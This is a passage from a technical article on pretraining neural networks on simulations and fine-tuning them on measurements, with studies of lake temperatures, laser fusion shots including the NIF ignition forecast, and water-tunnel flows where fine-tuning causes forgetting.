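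This experiment did not test the network on extreme conditions withheld from training. The training measurements came from 1980 to 1991 and 2003 to 2014, and the test measurements from the years in between, so the training data probably included similar weather. The network was also pretrained on simulations of the lake's response to the exact weather of the test years, although no measured water temperatures from those years were used in training. Someone preparing a model for a future heatwave would have to simulate plausible weather instead.

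### Pretraining on the wrong lake

To test how much the quality of the simulation matters, Jia and colleagues also pretrained networks on simulations of three lake shapes: a cone (close to Mendota's real shape), a barrel and a martini glass. Before fine-tuning, the errors were 2.47, 3.24 and 5.34 °C, respectively. After fine-tuning on about 160 measurements, the cone and barrel versions both reached about 1.6 °C. The martini glass version reached only 2.22 °C, no better than a network without pretraining. Wrong values for water clarity did much less harm.

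They also simulated a lake under Florida weather. The network pretrained on this lake had an error of 9.1 °C when applied directly to Mendota, compared with 2.5 °C for the one pretrained on Wisconsin weather. The simulator used default parameters in both cases, so most of the difference came from the simulated conditions. The network in the removed-cyclone experiment also did badly on conditions missing from its training data.

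Fine-tuning removed most of the added error. The error fell to 2.6 °C with 16 measurements from Mendota and to 1.8 °C with about 160, in both cases lower than without pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore help when a few measurements of the target conditions are available. In a coverage hole there are few or none, so the errors before fine-tuning are more relevant. These ranged from 2.5 to 9.1 °C, depending on how well the simulated conditions matched the real ones.

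### Outside the range of the training data

Read, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature*, tested the method more directly. They evaluated three types of model under several conditions, including sparse training data and predictions outside the range of the training data:

- a process-based model, the simulator calibrated on the training measurements;
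- a deep-learning model, an LSTM trained only on measurements;
- the combined model, an LSTM with the heat penalty and pretraining on uncalibrated simulations.

The study's *Data release* covers 68 lakes in Minnesota and Wisconsin from 1980 to 2018, with extra experiments on two of them, Lake Mendota and Sparkling Lake. For Mendota, the test measurements came from an instrumented buoy and manual sampling, so the researchers compared predictions with real lake temperatures rather than simulated ones.

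On these two lakes, the combined model was more accurate than both alternatives, but only when the pretraining data covered more varied conditions than the training period. If the measured summers at a lake were all mild, with surface water no warmer than 25 °C, simulating the same summers would give the network a less accurate account of conditions it could learn from the measurements. Simulating hotter summers would give it examples of water at 29 °C, and fine-tuning could then correct the simulator's general bias.

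Pretraining on Florida weather, which differs from Wisconsin's, left the network unable to predict Mendota's temperatures without measurements. The extra variation presumably has to include, or at least surround, the conditions the model will face. For the pump, simulating thousands of extra runs between 20 and 60 °C would be mostly wasted effort, and so would simulating only runs at 200 °C.

Across all 68 lakes, the median error was 1.65 °C for the combined model, 1.78 °C for the deep-learning model and 2.03 °C for the simulator. In a few lakes, one of the other two did better than the combined model. The method therefore works on many lakes, not just one famous one. But these errors measure typical accuracy over a test period, so they are weaker evidence about extremes than the experiments on the two lakes studied in detail.

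The combined model's advantage over the simulator also depends on how carefully the simulator is calibrated. With all the Mendota measurements, the calibrated simulator had an error of 2.25 °C in the 2018 paper and 1.84 °C in the 2020 paper. The combined model's error stayed at 1.38 °C, so the simulator's improvement reduced the advantage from 39% to 25%.

### Pretraining or physics penalty?

The combined model adds both a heat penalty and pretraining to the deep-learning model, so the 68-lake comparison cannot show which one helped. In 2018, Jia and colleagues tested each addition separately on networks trained for Lake Mendota. With about 160 measurements, the network alone had an error of 2.31 °C. The error fell to 2.16 °C with the heat penalty, 1.65 °C with pretraining, and 1.59 °C with both.

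Pretraining therefore provided most of the improvement. Adding the penalty to a pretrained network lowered the error by only 0.06 °C, much less than the variation between repeated runs. One reason may be that the simulated data already obey conservation of energy, so the network learns much of the same physics by imitating them. The simulator also supplies information that the penalty lacks, such as how heat moves between layers.

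The penalty could matter more in unfamiliar conditions. Jia and colleagues argue that patterns learned from one set of years or seasons may fail in another, whereas energy is conserved in all of them. Their Florida results slightly support this. After pretraining on the Florida lake and fine-tuning on about 160 measurements, the network had an error of 1.93 °C without the penalty and 1.76 °C with it. This reduction is about three times the one after Wisconsin pretraining, but still about as large as the variation between runs.

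However, the finding on variability suggests that the heat penalty alone was not sufficient. The combined model in Read and colleagues' study included the penalty but performed best only when the pretraining data were varied enough. A clearer answer would require testing the four versions from 2018 on measured conditions withheld from training.

Physical consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. On the Mendota test years, the calibrated simulator balanced its heat budget better than the network with the penalty did, but predicted temperatures less accurately. Raising λ makes the network balance the budget more strictly, but beyond some point its predictions get worse because the budget formula is a simplification.

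### Later work on lakes and rivers

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Predicting Water Temperature Dynamics of Unmonitored Lakes with Meta Transfer Learning* (2020) uses it in work on lakes that have no temperature measurements. *Enhancing Water Temperature Prediction in Stratified Reservoirs* replaces the General Lake Model with a reservoir simulator, again uncalibrated. *Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (2025) pretrains a single model on a broad range of simulated lake data, including temperature and dissolved oxygen, and then fine-tunes it.

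The risks of fine-tuning are easier to see in river forecasting. In *Fine Flood Forecasts*, Ryd and Nearing (2025) pretrained an LSTM on streamflow records from 6,375 river basins worldwide, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 159 randomly chosen basins. They repeated this with eight pretrained models, giving 1,272 pairs of model and basin. Because the pretraining data were measured rather than simulated, the experiment isolates the effect of fine-tuning when there is no simulator to correct.

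Fine-tuning raised the mean Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency from 0.47 to 0.54 and the median from 0.58 to 0.63. This score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. A model trained on one basin alone had a mean of 0.36, lower than the pretrained model with or without fine-tuning. Basins where the pretrained model had done badly tended to gain most, but this explained only 11% of the variation in the gains.

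Fine-tuning made the forecasts worse in 22% of the model-basin pairs. Averaging over the eight models for each basin reduced the share to 14%, so some of the failures depended on the particular pretrained model. The scores cover all the flows in the test period, so a basin's overall score could improve while its forecasts of the largest floods got worse.

These failures occurred even though Ryd and Nearing tried 50 combinations of training settings for each basin and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Measurements from the same river were therefore not always enough to tell whether fine-tuning would help. Freezing some of the network's layers limits how much fine-tuning can change the network, but engineers would still have to choose which layers to freeze, and in a coverage hole they have no measurements to check that choice.

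## Laser fusion experiments beyond the measured range

Laser fusion researchers often freeze layers of a network trained on simulations, because they may have only ten or twenty experiments, called shots, with which to correct it. In inertial confinement fusion, powerful lasers squeeze a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the nuclei fuse and release energy.

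The main facility for this work is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. It fires about ten full-scale shots a year with this fuel, according to *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). Each shot costs about $1 million, according to *Transformer-Powered Surrogates Close the ICF Simulation-Experiment Gap with Extremely Limited Data* (Olson, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Simulations are much cheaper, and a single study can use tens of thousands of them. But the simulators simplify the physics, and few measurements exist at such extreme temperatures and pressures to check them against.

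Fusion experiments are a good test of transfer learning because designers keep changing the laser pulse and the capsule to get more energy out. New shots therefore often fall outside the range of earlier ones, and each result shows whether a prediction was right. Researchers studying storms and lakes had to create such a test by leaving data out of training.

### Retraining two layers on 23 shots

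Humbird, Peterson and McClarren (2018), in *Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments*, used pretraining and fine-tuning to model 23 shots at the Omega laser in Rochester, New York. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Simulate 30,000 shots with a code called LILAC. Each run takes only about ten minutes because the code treats the capsule as a perfect sphere and calculates how conditions vary with distance from its centre. The runs cover many combinations of nine inputs, seven for the laser pulse and two for the dimensions of the capsule.
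2. Train five small neural networks to predict 19 results of a shot from the nine inputs.
3. Freeze the first three of each network's five layers of weights, so that further training cannot change them.
4. Retrain the last two layers on 20 of the measured shots, in steps less than a tenth of the original size, and test the network on the other three.

Only five of the 19 results had measurements for every shot. These were the number of neutrons released (the yield), the temperature of the fuel, the time of peak fusion, the duration of the burn, and the areal density, which is the density of the compressed fuel multiplied by its thickness. The researchers gave the other 14 results zero weight during retraining. They warn that predictions for these 14 may change in ways that make no physical sense, since no measurements constrain them. The same could happen to the pump monitor if engineers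 fine-tuned it on vibration readings and kept using its estimates of winding temperature.

On the shots left out of training, the retrained networks explained on average between 84% and 96% of the variation in each of the five measured quantities. For the yield, retraining had to change the prediction by more than a factor of ten on most shots. These percentages are rough because each network was tested on only three shots.

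### What freezing prevents

Freezing layers comes from image recognition. The early layers of an image network detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture, while the later layers detect details such as eyes or ears. Engineers can therefore keep the early layers fixed and retrain the later ones on a small set of new pictures. Applying this to fusion assumes that the simulator reproduces the broad relationships correctly and that retraining the last layers can correct most of its errors.

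A network with frozen layers can be written as

prediction = g(h(x))

where x is the design of the shot, h is the frozen layers and g is the retrained ones. In one of the Omega networks, h turns the nine inputs into 20 numbers, and g turns those 20 numbers into predictions. Measured shots can change how g combines the 20 numbers but not the numbers themselves. If h gives two designs the same 20 numbers, no amount of retraining can make their predictions differ.

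Freezing therefore preserves the similarities between designs that the network learned from the simulator, whether or not they are correct. This helps when a few noisy measurements would otherwise distort what the network learned from 30,000 simulations, but it does harm when the simulator omits something important. For example, if a pump simulator doesn't model boiling, the frozen layers aren't trained to separate conditions in which the liquid boils from those in which it doesn't.

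Even with its early layers frozen, a network can have more adjustable values than measurements. In the same Omega network, about 500 adjustable values in the last two layers affect the five measured quantities, while 20 shots supply only 100 measurements. The network could still overfit, so testing it on other shots is essential. Instead of freezing the early layers, some engineers let them learn more slowly than the later ones.

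### Predicting the newest shots

A random split mixes old and new shots, which makes the test easier than real use. Humbird and colleagues therefore also retrained their networks on the oldest 19 shots and predicted the newest four. The new designs lay outside the range of those 19 shots but inside the range of the simulations, like the pump at 95 °C. They report that the predictions were accurate.

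This test uses withheld measurements beyond the measured range, as a coverage hole requires, but it covers only four shots, which the researchers describe as small extrapolations. Before using any measurements, they had also adjusted the networks to a more detailed set of simulations, one for each of the 23 shots. Those simulations probably included some of the four test designs. This is legitimate, since researchers can simulate a design before firing it, but it means the networks learned from more than the 30,000 less detailed simulations and 19 shots.

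The researchers caution that the networks might be inaccurate far from the experimental data, and they recommend moving away from it in small steps. The Omega team had already worked this way with a simpler statistical model. They made the layer of frozen fuel slightly thicker, fired a shot, and updated the model with the result before predicting the next shot.

Humbird and colleagues also used their networks to search for the design that maximised yield × (areal density)², a measure of how close a shot comes to ignition. The retrained network's best design was a thick capsule driven at low power, with changes to the early part of the laser pulse that should suppress instabilities in the collapsing shell. The simulator models the capsule as a perfect sphere, so it cannot produce those instabilities. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the network must have learned their effect from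 the measured shots. The Omega team's separate analysis also favoured thicker fuel, which is encouraging, but Humbird and colleagues don't report a shot using the network's design.

In *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird and Peterson (2022) required each new design in their search to lie in a small region around the best one so far, because they consider transfer learning unreliable at extrapolating. The region shrank after a large improvement in yield and grew after a poor result.

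They tested this search on imitation experiments. A neural network trained on 2,000 simulations stood in for the simulator, and a randomly distorted version of it stood in for reality:

experimental yield = A × simulator(B × design) + noise

A and B are random matrices that distort the simulator's outputs and inputs. With the more complicated distortions, the transfer-learning model reached about 90% of the highest possible yield within 20 experiments. A network trained only on the experiments levelled off at 85%, and the usual method of adjusting the simulator's laser settings at about 70%. However, the same A and B apply across the whole range of designs, so the imitation reality contains no new physics that matters only beyond the measured range. Such physics is the main danger in a coverage hole.

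### When an intermediate simulator helps

Researchers can often choose between fast, crude simulators and slow, detailed ones. Humbird, Peterson and McClarren proposed combining them in a method they call hierarchical transfer learning. They pretrain a model on many fast simulations, retrain it on fewer detailed ones, and finally retrain it on measurements.

They first tried it on a problem simple enough to check by hand, with this formula as the "experiment":

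x e^(ax) = x + ax² + a²x³/2 + …

Here x lies between −1 and 1, and a between 0 and 1. The low-fidelity simulator keeps only the first term, x, and the high-fidelity simulator keeps the first two, x + ax². When x and a are both 1, the true value is about 2.72, the low-fidelity simulator gives 1, and the high-fidelity simulator gives 2.

The table shows how much of the variation in the experiment each route explained. The ± figures show how much the score varied over five random splits of the data.

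| Training data, in order | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| 100 experiments | 0.994 ± 0.004 |
| 100 high-fidelity simulations, 25 experiments | 0.994 ± 0.006 |
| 100 low-fidelity simulations, 25 experiments | 0.954 ± 0.041 |
| 100 low-fidelity simulations, 50 high-fidelity simulations, 25 experiments | 0.981 ± 0.025 |

The low-fidelity simulator does not include *a*, so a network pretrained only on its output must learn the whole effect of *a* from 25 experiments. With the intermediate step, the network learns most of that effect from 50 high-fidelity simulations and only the remaining terms from the experiments. In further trials, about 30 high-fidelity simulations were enough.

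Humbird and colleagues conclude that including the intermediate step is better than going directly from low-fidelity simulations to experiments. The scores tend to support this, but the two routes' scores overlap considerably across the five splits, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method is also only worthwhile when the detailed simulations cost less than the experiments they replace.

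At Omega, the detailed simulator took about ten hours per run instead of ten minutes. It included the transfer of energy between crossing laser beams and better models of how heat moves and how matter behaves under pressure. The networks learned to reproduce its results well from no more than 23 runs, but the intermediate step did not significantly improve predictions of the measured shots. With that step, the score for yield was lower (0.82 against 0.96) and the scores for the other four quantities were higher, but all these differences could have been due to chance.

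The reason was that the simulations that needed more computing were no closer to the measurements than those that needed less. Both versions of the code treat the capsule as a perfect sphere, so they omit the uneven compression and instabilities that degrade real shots. In the formula example, each added term brings the simulator closer to the truth, but refining a real simulator may not, because correcting one error can expose another that had been cancelling it out.

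An intermediate simulator is therefore worth using if it is closer to reality, and including more physics or taking longer to run does not necessarily make it so. Researchers at Omega could check this against 23 shots. In a coverage hole, they would have to assume that the simulator that is more accurate under measured conditions is also more accurate there.

### Correcting simulations at the National Ignition Facility

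The Omega method is difficult to apply at NIF. Omega's lasers hit the capsule directly in these experiments, while NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that compress the capsule. The most detailed simulations cover only the capsule, so their inputs describe the X-rays, but experimenters control the laser. NIF designs also vary in so many ways that it is hard to find more than a dozen shots within any range defined by ten inputs.

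Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, avoided both problems by correcting the simulator's results instead of predicting a shot from its design. They trained an autoencoder on 160,000 capsule simulations to learn how seven results of a shot vary together. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. They then retrained its last two layers to turn a shot's simulated results into the measured ones.

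The measured data came from 47 shots. The researchers added the 40 oldest to the training set one at a time, in chronological order, and always tested on the newest seven. The table gives the average error on those seven shots, with separate rows for fusion reactions between deuterium and tritium (DT) and between two deuterium nuclei (DD).

| Quantity | Simulation alone | After retraining on 20 shots |
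|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of burn | 50% | 14% |
| DT yield (log scale) | 73% | 3% |
| DT fuel temperature | 200% | 7% |
| DD yield (log scale) | 87% | 7% |
| DD fuel temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Down-scatter ratio, an indicator of fuel density | 14% | 8% |

The paper reports this as a fall in average error from 110% to less than 7%, although the separate figures average slightly above 7%. An error of 3% on a log scale doesn't mean the predicted yield was within 3% of the measured yield. Even so, the improvement is large, and it was measured on shots fired after all those in the training set.

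The size of the improvement depended partly on how inaccurate the simulations were to begin with. To save computing time, Humbird and colleagues simulated each shot with a one-dimensional model of the metal cylinder and made none of the usual adjustments to match earlier experiments. A better calibrated simulation would have left less error to correct, much as calibrating the lake simulator reduced the combined model's advantage.

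The test also provides little evidence about extremes. The method works because shots with very different designs tend to produce similar results, so the training set contains many examples near each new one. The error stopped falling after 15 to 20 shots, which the researchers attribute partly to this similarity and partly to the network's small size. A shot with a far higher yield than any of the 47 would fall outside the range in which the network had learned to correct the simulator.

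### Choosing training settings with ten shots

Engineers must choose which layer to retrain, how large the training steps should be and when to stop. They usually try several settings and keep the ones that do best on validation data, which are measurements held out from training. With ten shots, holding out enough for a reliable comparison would leave too few for training.

Olson and colleagues worked on this problem with ten NIF shots from a 2018 campaign. They pretrained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 90,000 simulations and retrained only a small part of it. To choose the settings, they used leave-one-out validation:

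1. Put one shot aside for the final test, which leaves nine.
2. Retrain the network on eight of the nine and measure its error on the ninth.
3. Repeat until each of the nine has been the one left out, and average the errors.
4. Do this for every combination of settings, choose one combination, retrain with it on all nine shots, and predict the test shot.

No shot is permanently lost to validation, but an average over nine shots is noisy. The researchers compared 6,048 combinations of settings, so some were bound to get a low error by luck. To guard against this, they also considered how well similar settings did:

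smoothed error = ½ × own error + ½ × average error of neighbouring settings

Two combinations are neighbours if they differ by one increment in a single setting, for example if one uses the next larger training step size. If a combination has a low error but its neighbours have high errors, its result was probably luck, and smoothing raises its score.

In a harder version, the researchers trained on seven shots and tested on three, using all 120 ways of dividing the ten. Choosing by smoothed error gave an average squared error of 0.63 on the numerical results, compared with 1.03 for choosing by lowest validation error. The two methods did equally well with 50 training examples and ten validation examples from an artificial dataset, so smoothing is mainly useful when data are very scarce.

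Smoothing makes the choice of settings less noisy, but it still favours settings that work on shots like the ten already fired, which all came from one campaign. Settings that predict a typical shot well might extrapolate badly, for example by letting the network fit the measured range too closely. Engineers who care about extremes could validate on the most extreme measured shots instead of leaving out each shot in turn. The choice would then depend on very few shots, but more relevant ones.

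### The forecast of fusion ignition

Ignition is the hardest case for any correction learned from earlier shots. Olson and colleagues describe it as a drastic change in behaviour, in which the fuel generates more energy than it loses and the reaction sustains itself. A small error in the predicted temperature has little effect on the predicted yield below that point, but near it can change whether the fuel is predicted to ignite. In practice, NIF researchers count a shot as ignition if the fusion energy released exceeds the laser energy delivered.

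Earlier forecasts of the laser energy needed for ignition had been both too low and too high. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that researchers had predicted ignition at about 1 megajoule (MJ), but that NIF at first failed to achieve it with about 2 MJ. The paper gives estimates of 5 to 10 MJ as of July 2022, depending on the model. NIF achieved ignition that December with 2.05 MJ.

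The team behind the December forecast started from a shot in August 2021, which released 1.35 MJ of fusion energy from a 1.9 MJ laser pulse. Repeat shots of the same design showed that its yield was extremely sensitive to small differences between capsules and between laser pulses. For the new design, engineers raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ and made the capsule slightly thicker. Kustowski and colleagues describe how the team predicted its performance:

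1. Train a neural network on about 30,000 simulations of the August 2021 design. Its eight inputs describe things that are hard to observe directly, such as uneven compression and capsule material mixing into the fuel.
2. For each measured shot of that design, work out which values of the inputs would reproduce the measurements. This step uses Bayesian inference, which gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. It takes about a million evaluations, so running the simulator itself would be far too slow.
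3. Combine the shots to estimate how much these inputs vary from one shot to the next.
4. Run a few dozen simulations of the new design and retrain the network on them.
5. Feed the estimated variation into the retrained network. The share of predicted yields above the laser energy is the probability of ignition.

The team used Bayesian inference to incorporate measured shots into the forecast. This adjusted the inputs to a simulation-trained network but not its weights, so the forecast did not test the layer retraining used at Omega. The team used transfer learning only to move the network from simulations of one design to simulations of another. The forecasting method assumes that the new design will have the same kinds of imperfection as the old one, and that the simulator correctly predicts how extra laser energy and a thicker capsule change the result. A related Bayesian approach estimates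 the discrepancy between simulation and measurement as a separate term.

Kustowski and colleagues give a 48% probability of ignition for the new design and 7% for the August 2021 design. LLNL gives 50.2% and 17.3%. It reports that the team showed its predictions to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. In that shot, on December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 MJ and the fuel released 3.15 MJ.

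The peer-reviewed paper *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the probability of ignition above 70%, and its abstract presents this as a prediction made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the figure as 74%. But LLNL reports that the analysis the team completed in late November 2022 gave just over 50%, and a talk abstract from Imperial College London describes a prediction of around 50% a week before the experiment. About 50% is therefore the safer figure to use as the forecast.

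The successful shot is fair evidence that the new design was better than the old one, since ignition was about seven times as likely at 48% as at 7%. It is much weaker evidence on whether the right figure was 48% or 74%, because success was quite likely either way. A failure would not have refuted a forecast of 48% either. The yield was a stricter test of the predictions. LLNL reports that the team expected two to three times the yield of the August 2021 shot, and the measured yield was 2.3 times as high.

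It is also impossible to tell from this shot how much the neural network contributed. Designers had chosen the changes using conventional simulations, and LLNL's scientists expected a strong result before the team finished its analysis. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, told LLNL that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Measuring the network's contribution would require comparing its forecasts with those of the designers and their usual simulator over many shots.

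Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the 2.05 MJ design agreed with the predictions, though in the abstract of their talk they claim only that subsequent experiments "begin to form a validation set". Shots that repeat a design test the predicted spread of yields, but they don't test another step beyond the measured range. The ignition shot did take such a step, but the increase in laser energy was small, about 8%, even though the yield more than doubled. The team has also used simulations to project what a more powerful laser could achieve, and found that performance may level off after an upgrade, but no shot has yet tested the method at those energies.

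## Water-tunnel flows and forgetting during fine-tuning

The fusion researchers froze most of each network so that a handful of shots could not overwrite what it had learned from thousands of simulations. If engineers let every weight change instead, the model can forget what it learned from simulated extremes while its error on ordinary measurements keeps falling. This loss is easy to miss because engineers usually test a fine-tuned model on the same kind of data they fine-tuned it on.

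Flowing water is a good subject for studying forgetting because researchers can simulate and measure the same flow under the same conditions, then test a network on both kinds of data before and after fine-tuning.

### How ordinary data change predictions elsewhere

A network doesn't keep what it knows about cool liquid and hot liquid in separate places. The same weights produce both predictions, so correcting one usually changes the other. Suppose a model of the pump's vibration has only two weights, a and b:

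vibration = a + b × (temperature − 40)

Pretraining on simulated data gives a = 2.4 and b = 0.03, so the model predicts 3.0 mm/s at 60 °C and 4.5 mm/s at 110 °C. The sensor on the real pump shows 2.4 mm/s at 40 °C and 3.2 mm/s at 60 °C. Fine-tuning raises b to 0.04, which fits both readings exactly. It also raises the prediction at 110 °C to 5.2 mm/s, although nobody has measured the pump at that temperature.

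Fine-tuning could make the prediction at 110 °C better or worse, because it minimises the average error on the measured readings, which include none at that temperature. In a network with millions of weights, many settings fit the cool readings about equally well but give different predictions for hot liquid, and the loss does not favour the settings that preserve what the network learned from the simulator.

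In 2022, Kumar and colleagues described a similar problem in image classifiers. They found that fine-tuning a whole network can distort its pretrained features, the internal quantities it computes from an input. The network can then do worse on unfamiliar data than if they had retrained only its last layer.

Researchers have since tried several remedies for forgetting in networks that model physics, and *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) describes some of them. PhysGuard restricts updates that would disturb the weights most important to the physics. Another method freezes the shared part of the network and trains a small add-on for each new task. This prevents forgetting by design, but the shared part can't adapt to measured data. A third method, replay, mixes some of the old simulated data into fine-tuning.

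### Pairing simulations with measurements

The largest of these experiments use RealPDEBench, a collection of 736 measured and simulated trajectories that Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealPDEBench*, assembled to test how well machine-learning models predict real physical systems. Each trajectory records how a flow or a flame changes over time under one set of conditions. The collection covers five systems:

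- water flowing past a fixed cylinder;
- water flowing past a cylinder that a motor moves back and forth;
- water flowing past a cylinder that the flow itself sets vibrating, as wind can do to a bridge;
- water flowing past a foil, a wing-like shape, at various speeds and angles;
- a swirling flame of ammonia, methane and air.

For the four water systems, the researchers scattered glass beads a hundredth of a millimetre across into a water tunnel, lit a thin sheet of the flow with a laser, and filmed the beads with a high-speed camera. Software calculated the water's velocity from the beads' movement. For the flame, a camera recorded the light from one kind of molecule. The researchers also simulated every measured condition.

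They trained each network in three ways and always tested it on measured data:

1. Train on simulated data only.
2. Train on measured data only.
3. Pretrain on simulated data, then fine-tune on measured data.

During training on simulated data, the researchers added noise to imitate the camera's. They also randomly hid quantities that the real sensors don't record, so that the network would learn to work without them.

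Hu and colleagues tested on whole operating conditions that they had kept out of the measured training set but that the simulated set still included. In this respect the test resembles a coverage hole, but the scores are averages over all the test conditions, so they don't show how accurate the networks were at the ends of the range.

The table gives the average root-mean-square error of ten networks, counting two sizes of one model separately. The combustion row averages seven of them. All errors are multiplied by 100, and the last column compares pretraining followed by fine-tuning with training on measured data only.

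| System | Simulated only | Measured only | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% |
| Motor-driven cylinder | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.19 | 3% |
| Vibrating cylinder | 3.4 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 4% |
| Foil | 2.7 | 1.46 | 1.28 | 12% |
| Combustion | 3.9 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 4% |

The foil result is probably too favourable. Hu and colleagues list identical fine-tuned errors for two different networks. Cho and Park (2026) evaluated the released version of one of them in *Beyond Simulation* and found an error of 1.97 rather than the reported 1.38. Using 1.97 lowers the average error reduction for the foil to about 8%.

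Pretraining on simulated data helped on average in every system, but the gains were modest. Some networks got worse, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent. One network's error on the fixed cylinder rose from 5.4 to 5.8. Faster training was a more common benefit. Most pretrained networks needed fewer updates to match the best result from measured data alone, and one needed only a ninth as many on the fixed cylinder.

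Training on simulated data alone was a poor substitute for training on measured data. Using measured data instead lowered the relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the measured signal) by between 9% and 79%, depending on the network and the system. For the motor-driven and vibrating cylinders, the average root-mean-square error was more than twice as high after training on simulated data as after training on measured data.

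### Why combustion was harder

The flame was the hardest system to predict. U-Net, a standard image-processing network, had a relative error of 73% after training on simulated data, 55% after training on measured data, and 54% after pretraining and fine-tuning. On the four water systems, U-Net's error after pretraining and fine-tuning was 1% to 7%. The worst network trained only on simulated flames had a relative error of 110%, higher than the 100% error from predicting no light at all.

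Flames are difficult partly because turbulence, chemistry, heat and sound all affect one another, and the simulator only approximates how turbulence and chemistry interact. The camera also records only one of the sixteen quantities that the networks predict, so fine-tuning cannot directly correct the other fifteen.

Pretraining lowered the average error on combustion by 4%, but by less than 1% when one network is excluded. The conditions that engineers most want to simulate often resemble the flame more than the cylinder, because several physical processes become important at once.

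### Two rounds of forgetting

Mian and colleagues used the fixed-cylinder data to measure forgetting in Walrus, a much larger network with 1.3 billion weights. Its developers pretrained it only on simulations. These covered 19 kinds of physical system, including sound waves and magnetised fluids, but not flow past a cylinder. Walrus predicts the change from one frame to the next, then uses its prediction as input for the following step.

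The researchers fine-tuned the model first on simulated flow past a cylinder and then on measured flow. The data cover Reynolds numbers from 1,800 to 12,000. The Reynolds number rises with the speed of the flow and the width of the cylinder, and a higher value usually means more turbulence. Across this range, whirlpools break away from alternate sides of the cylinder in a regular rhythm that becomes more chaotic as the Reynolds number rises.

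The first stage damaged what Walrus had learned about other systems. After 20 passes through the training schedule, or 4,000 updates, its error had risen on all ten of the original datasets that the researchers checked. The increase ranged from 7% for magnetised fluids to 35-fold for one set of waves. The 35-fold increase was small in absolute terms because the original error was only about 0.1%. The largest absolute increase was for sound waves in a maze, from 4% to 40%.

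Walrus tended to forget more about datasets for which it used internal features similar to those it used for the cylinder, and about datasets in which the picture changed a lot between frames. Together, these two factors explained 82% of the variation in forgetting. If similarity matters in the same way for machines, models could be especially likely to forget simulated extremes, since a hot pump and a cool pump probably share many features. But this analysis used only ten datasets, and the same factors explained much less of the forgetting in the second stage.

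The second stage is closer to the usual use of transfer learning. In it, Walrus improved steadily on measured flow while getting worse on simulated flow, so the forgetting would be hard to notice from the measured flow alone. Before training on measurements, its error on measured flow was 0.447, where 1 would be as large as the flow velocity itself. That error fell to 0.238 after 20 passes and 0.198 after 100. Meanwhile, its error on simulated flow rose about eightfold, from 0.045 to 0.377, with most of the increase in the first 20 passes.

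Successful adaptation should cause some of that rise. The simulator is two-dimensional and its output differs from the measured flow, so a network that predicted the real flow perfectly would still disagree with the simulation. The figure of 0.377 therefore combines the loss of useful knowledge with the correction of the simulator's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Training on the simulated cylinder first still reduced the error on measured flow after 100 passes, from 0.219 to 0.198. Most of the improvement came in the later part of each forecast, and the versions with and without simulated training were about equally accurate over the first few steps. The advantage was much larger before any training on measured flow, when the error was 0.447 with simulated training and 1.817 without it.

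### Why the forecasts froze

The second stage failed completely until the researchers changed how they scaled the data. The systems in Walrus's training data involve very different quantities, so the network divides each one by its typical size, σ:

scaled value = x / σ, where σ = √(average of x²)

Walrus normally calculates σ from each short sequence of input frames and scales the predicted change in a similar way. With this setting, it never learned the rhythm of the real flow, even after 40 passes through the measured training data. Its forecasts became almost still, while the real whirlpools kept moving downstream.

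The researchers suspect that the scale shrank as the forecast went on. Walrus uses its own predictions as input for later steps, so if it predicts slightly too little change, the next step starts from frames that vary less, and the typical change becomes smaller. For example, if each change were 10% smaller than the one before, the change after 60 steps would be about 0.2% of its original size. Predicting almost no change may also have become a shortcut that training on measured flow did not remove.

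Calculating σ once from the whole dataset solved the problem. The scale then stays fixed throughout the forecast, and the network can also distinguish strong flows from weak ones, a difference that rescaling each sequence partly hides. But a fixed scale could cause trouble in a coverage hole, because a flow much stronger than any in the dataset would produce inputs larger than any the network had trained on.

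### Replaying a little simulation

Replay minimises the same weighted sum of errors as mixing, but it starts from a pretrained model and can use a very small share of simulated data. Mian and colleagues found that with 1% simulated data, the error on simulated flow ended below 0.13 instead of at 0.377, though it had been 0.045 before training on measurements. With more than 60% simulated data, the network became more accurate on simulated flow than it had been before that training. The researchers report that Walrus still adapted effectively to the measured flow.

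Such a small share may be enough because the network has already learned the simulated flow and needs only occasional correction when its weights drift. For the pump, engineers could save the simulated runs between 60 and 120 °C and replay mostly those, since measurements cover the cooler range.

These results come from one network and one kind of flow, with a single training run for each setting, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary across repeated runs. The researchers replayed only the simulated cylinder, which doesn't restore what Walrus forgot about sound waves in the first stage. Their error measure could also miss some physical errors, such as a forecast that no longer conserves energy.

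The study did not reserve extreme conditions for testing either. The training, validation and test sets all contain a range of Reynolds numbers, and measured examples were available across that range. The study showed that replay preserves the network's accuracy on simulated flow, but it did not test whether replay improves predictions of real flow beyond the measured range.

### Retaining a prediction and repairing parts of it

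Cho and Park tried to avoid overwriting useful predictions by correcting the network's output instead of continuing to change its weights. Their method relies on the fact that any picture of a flow is a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. Long waves describe the broad current and short ones describe small eddies, and a network can be accurate on one and poor on the other. The method has five steps:

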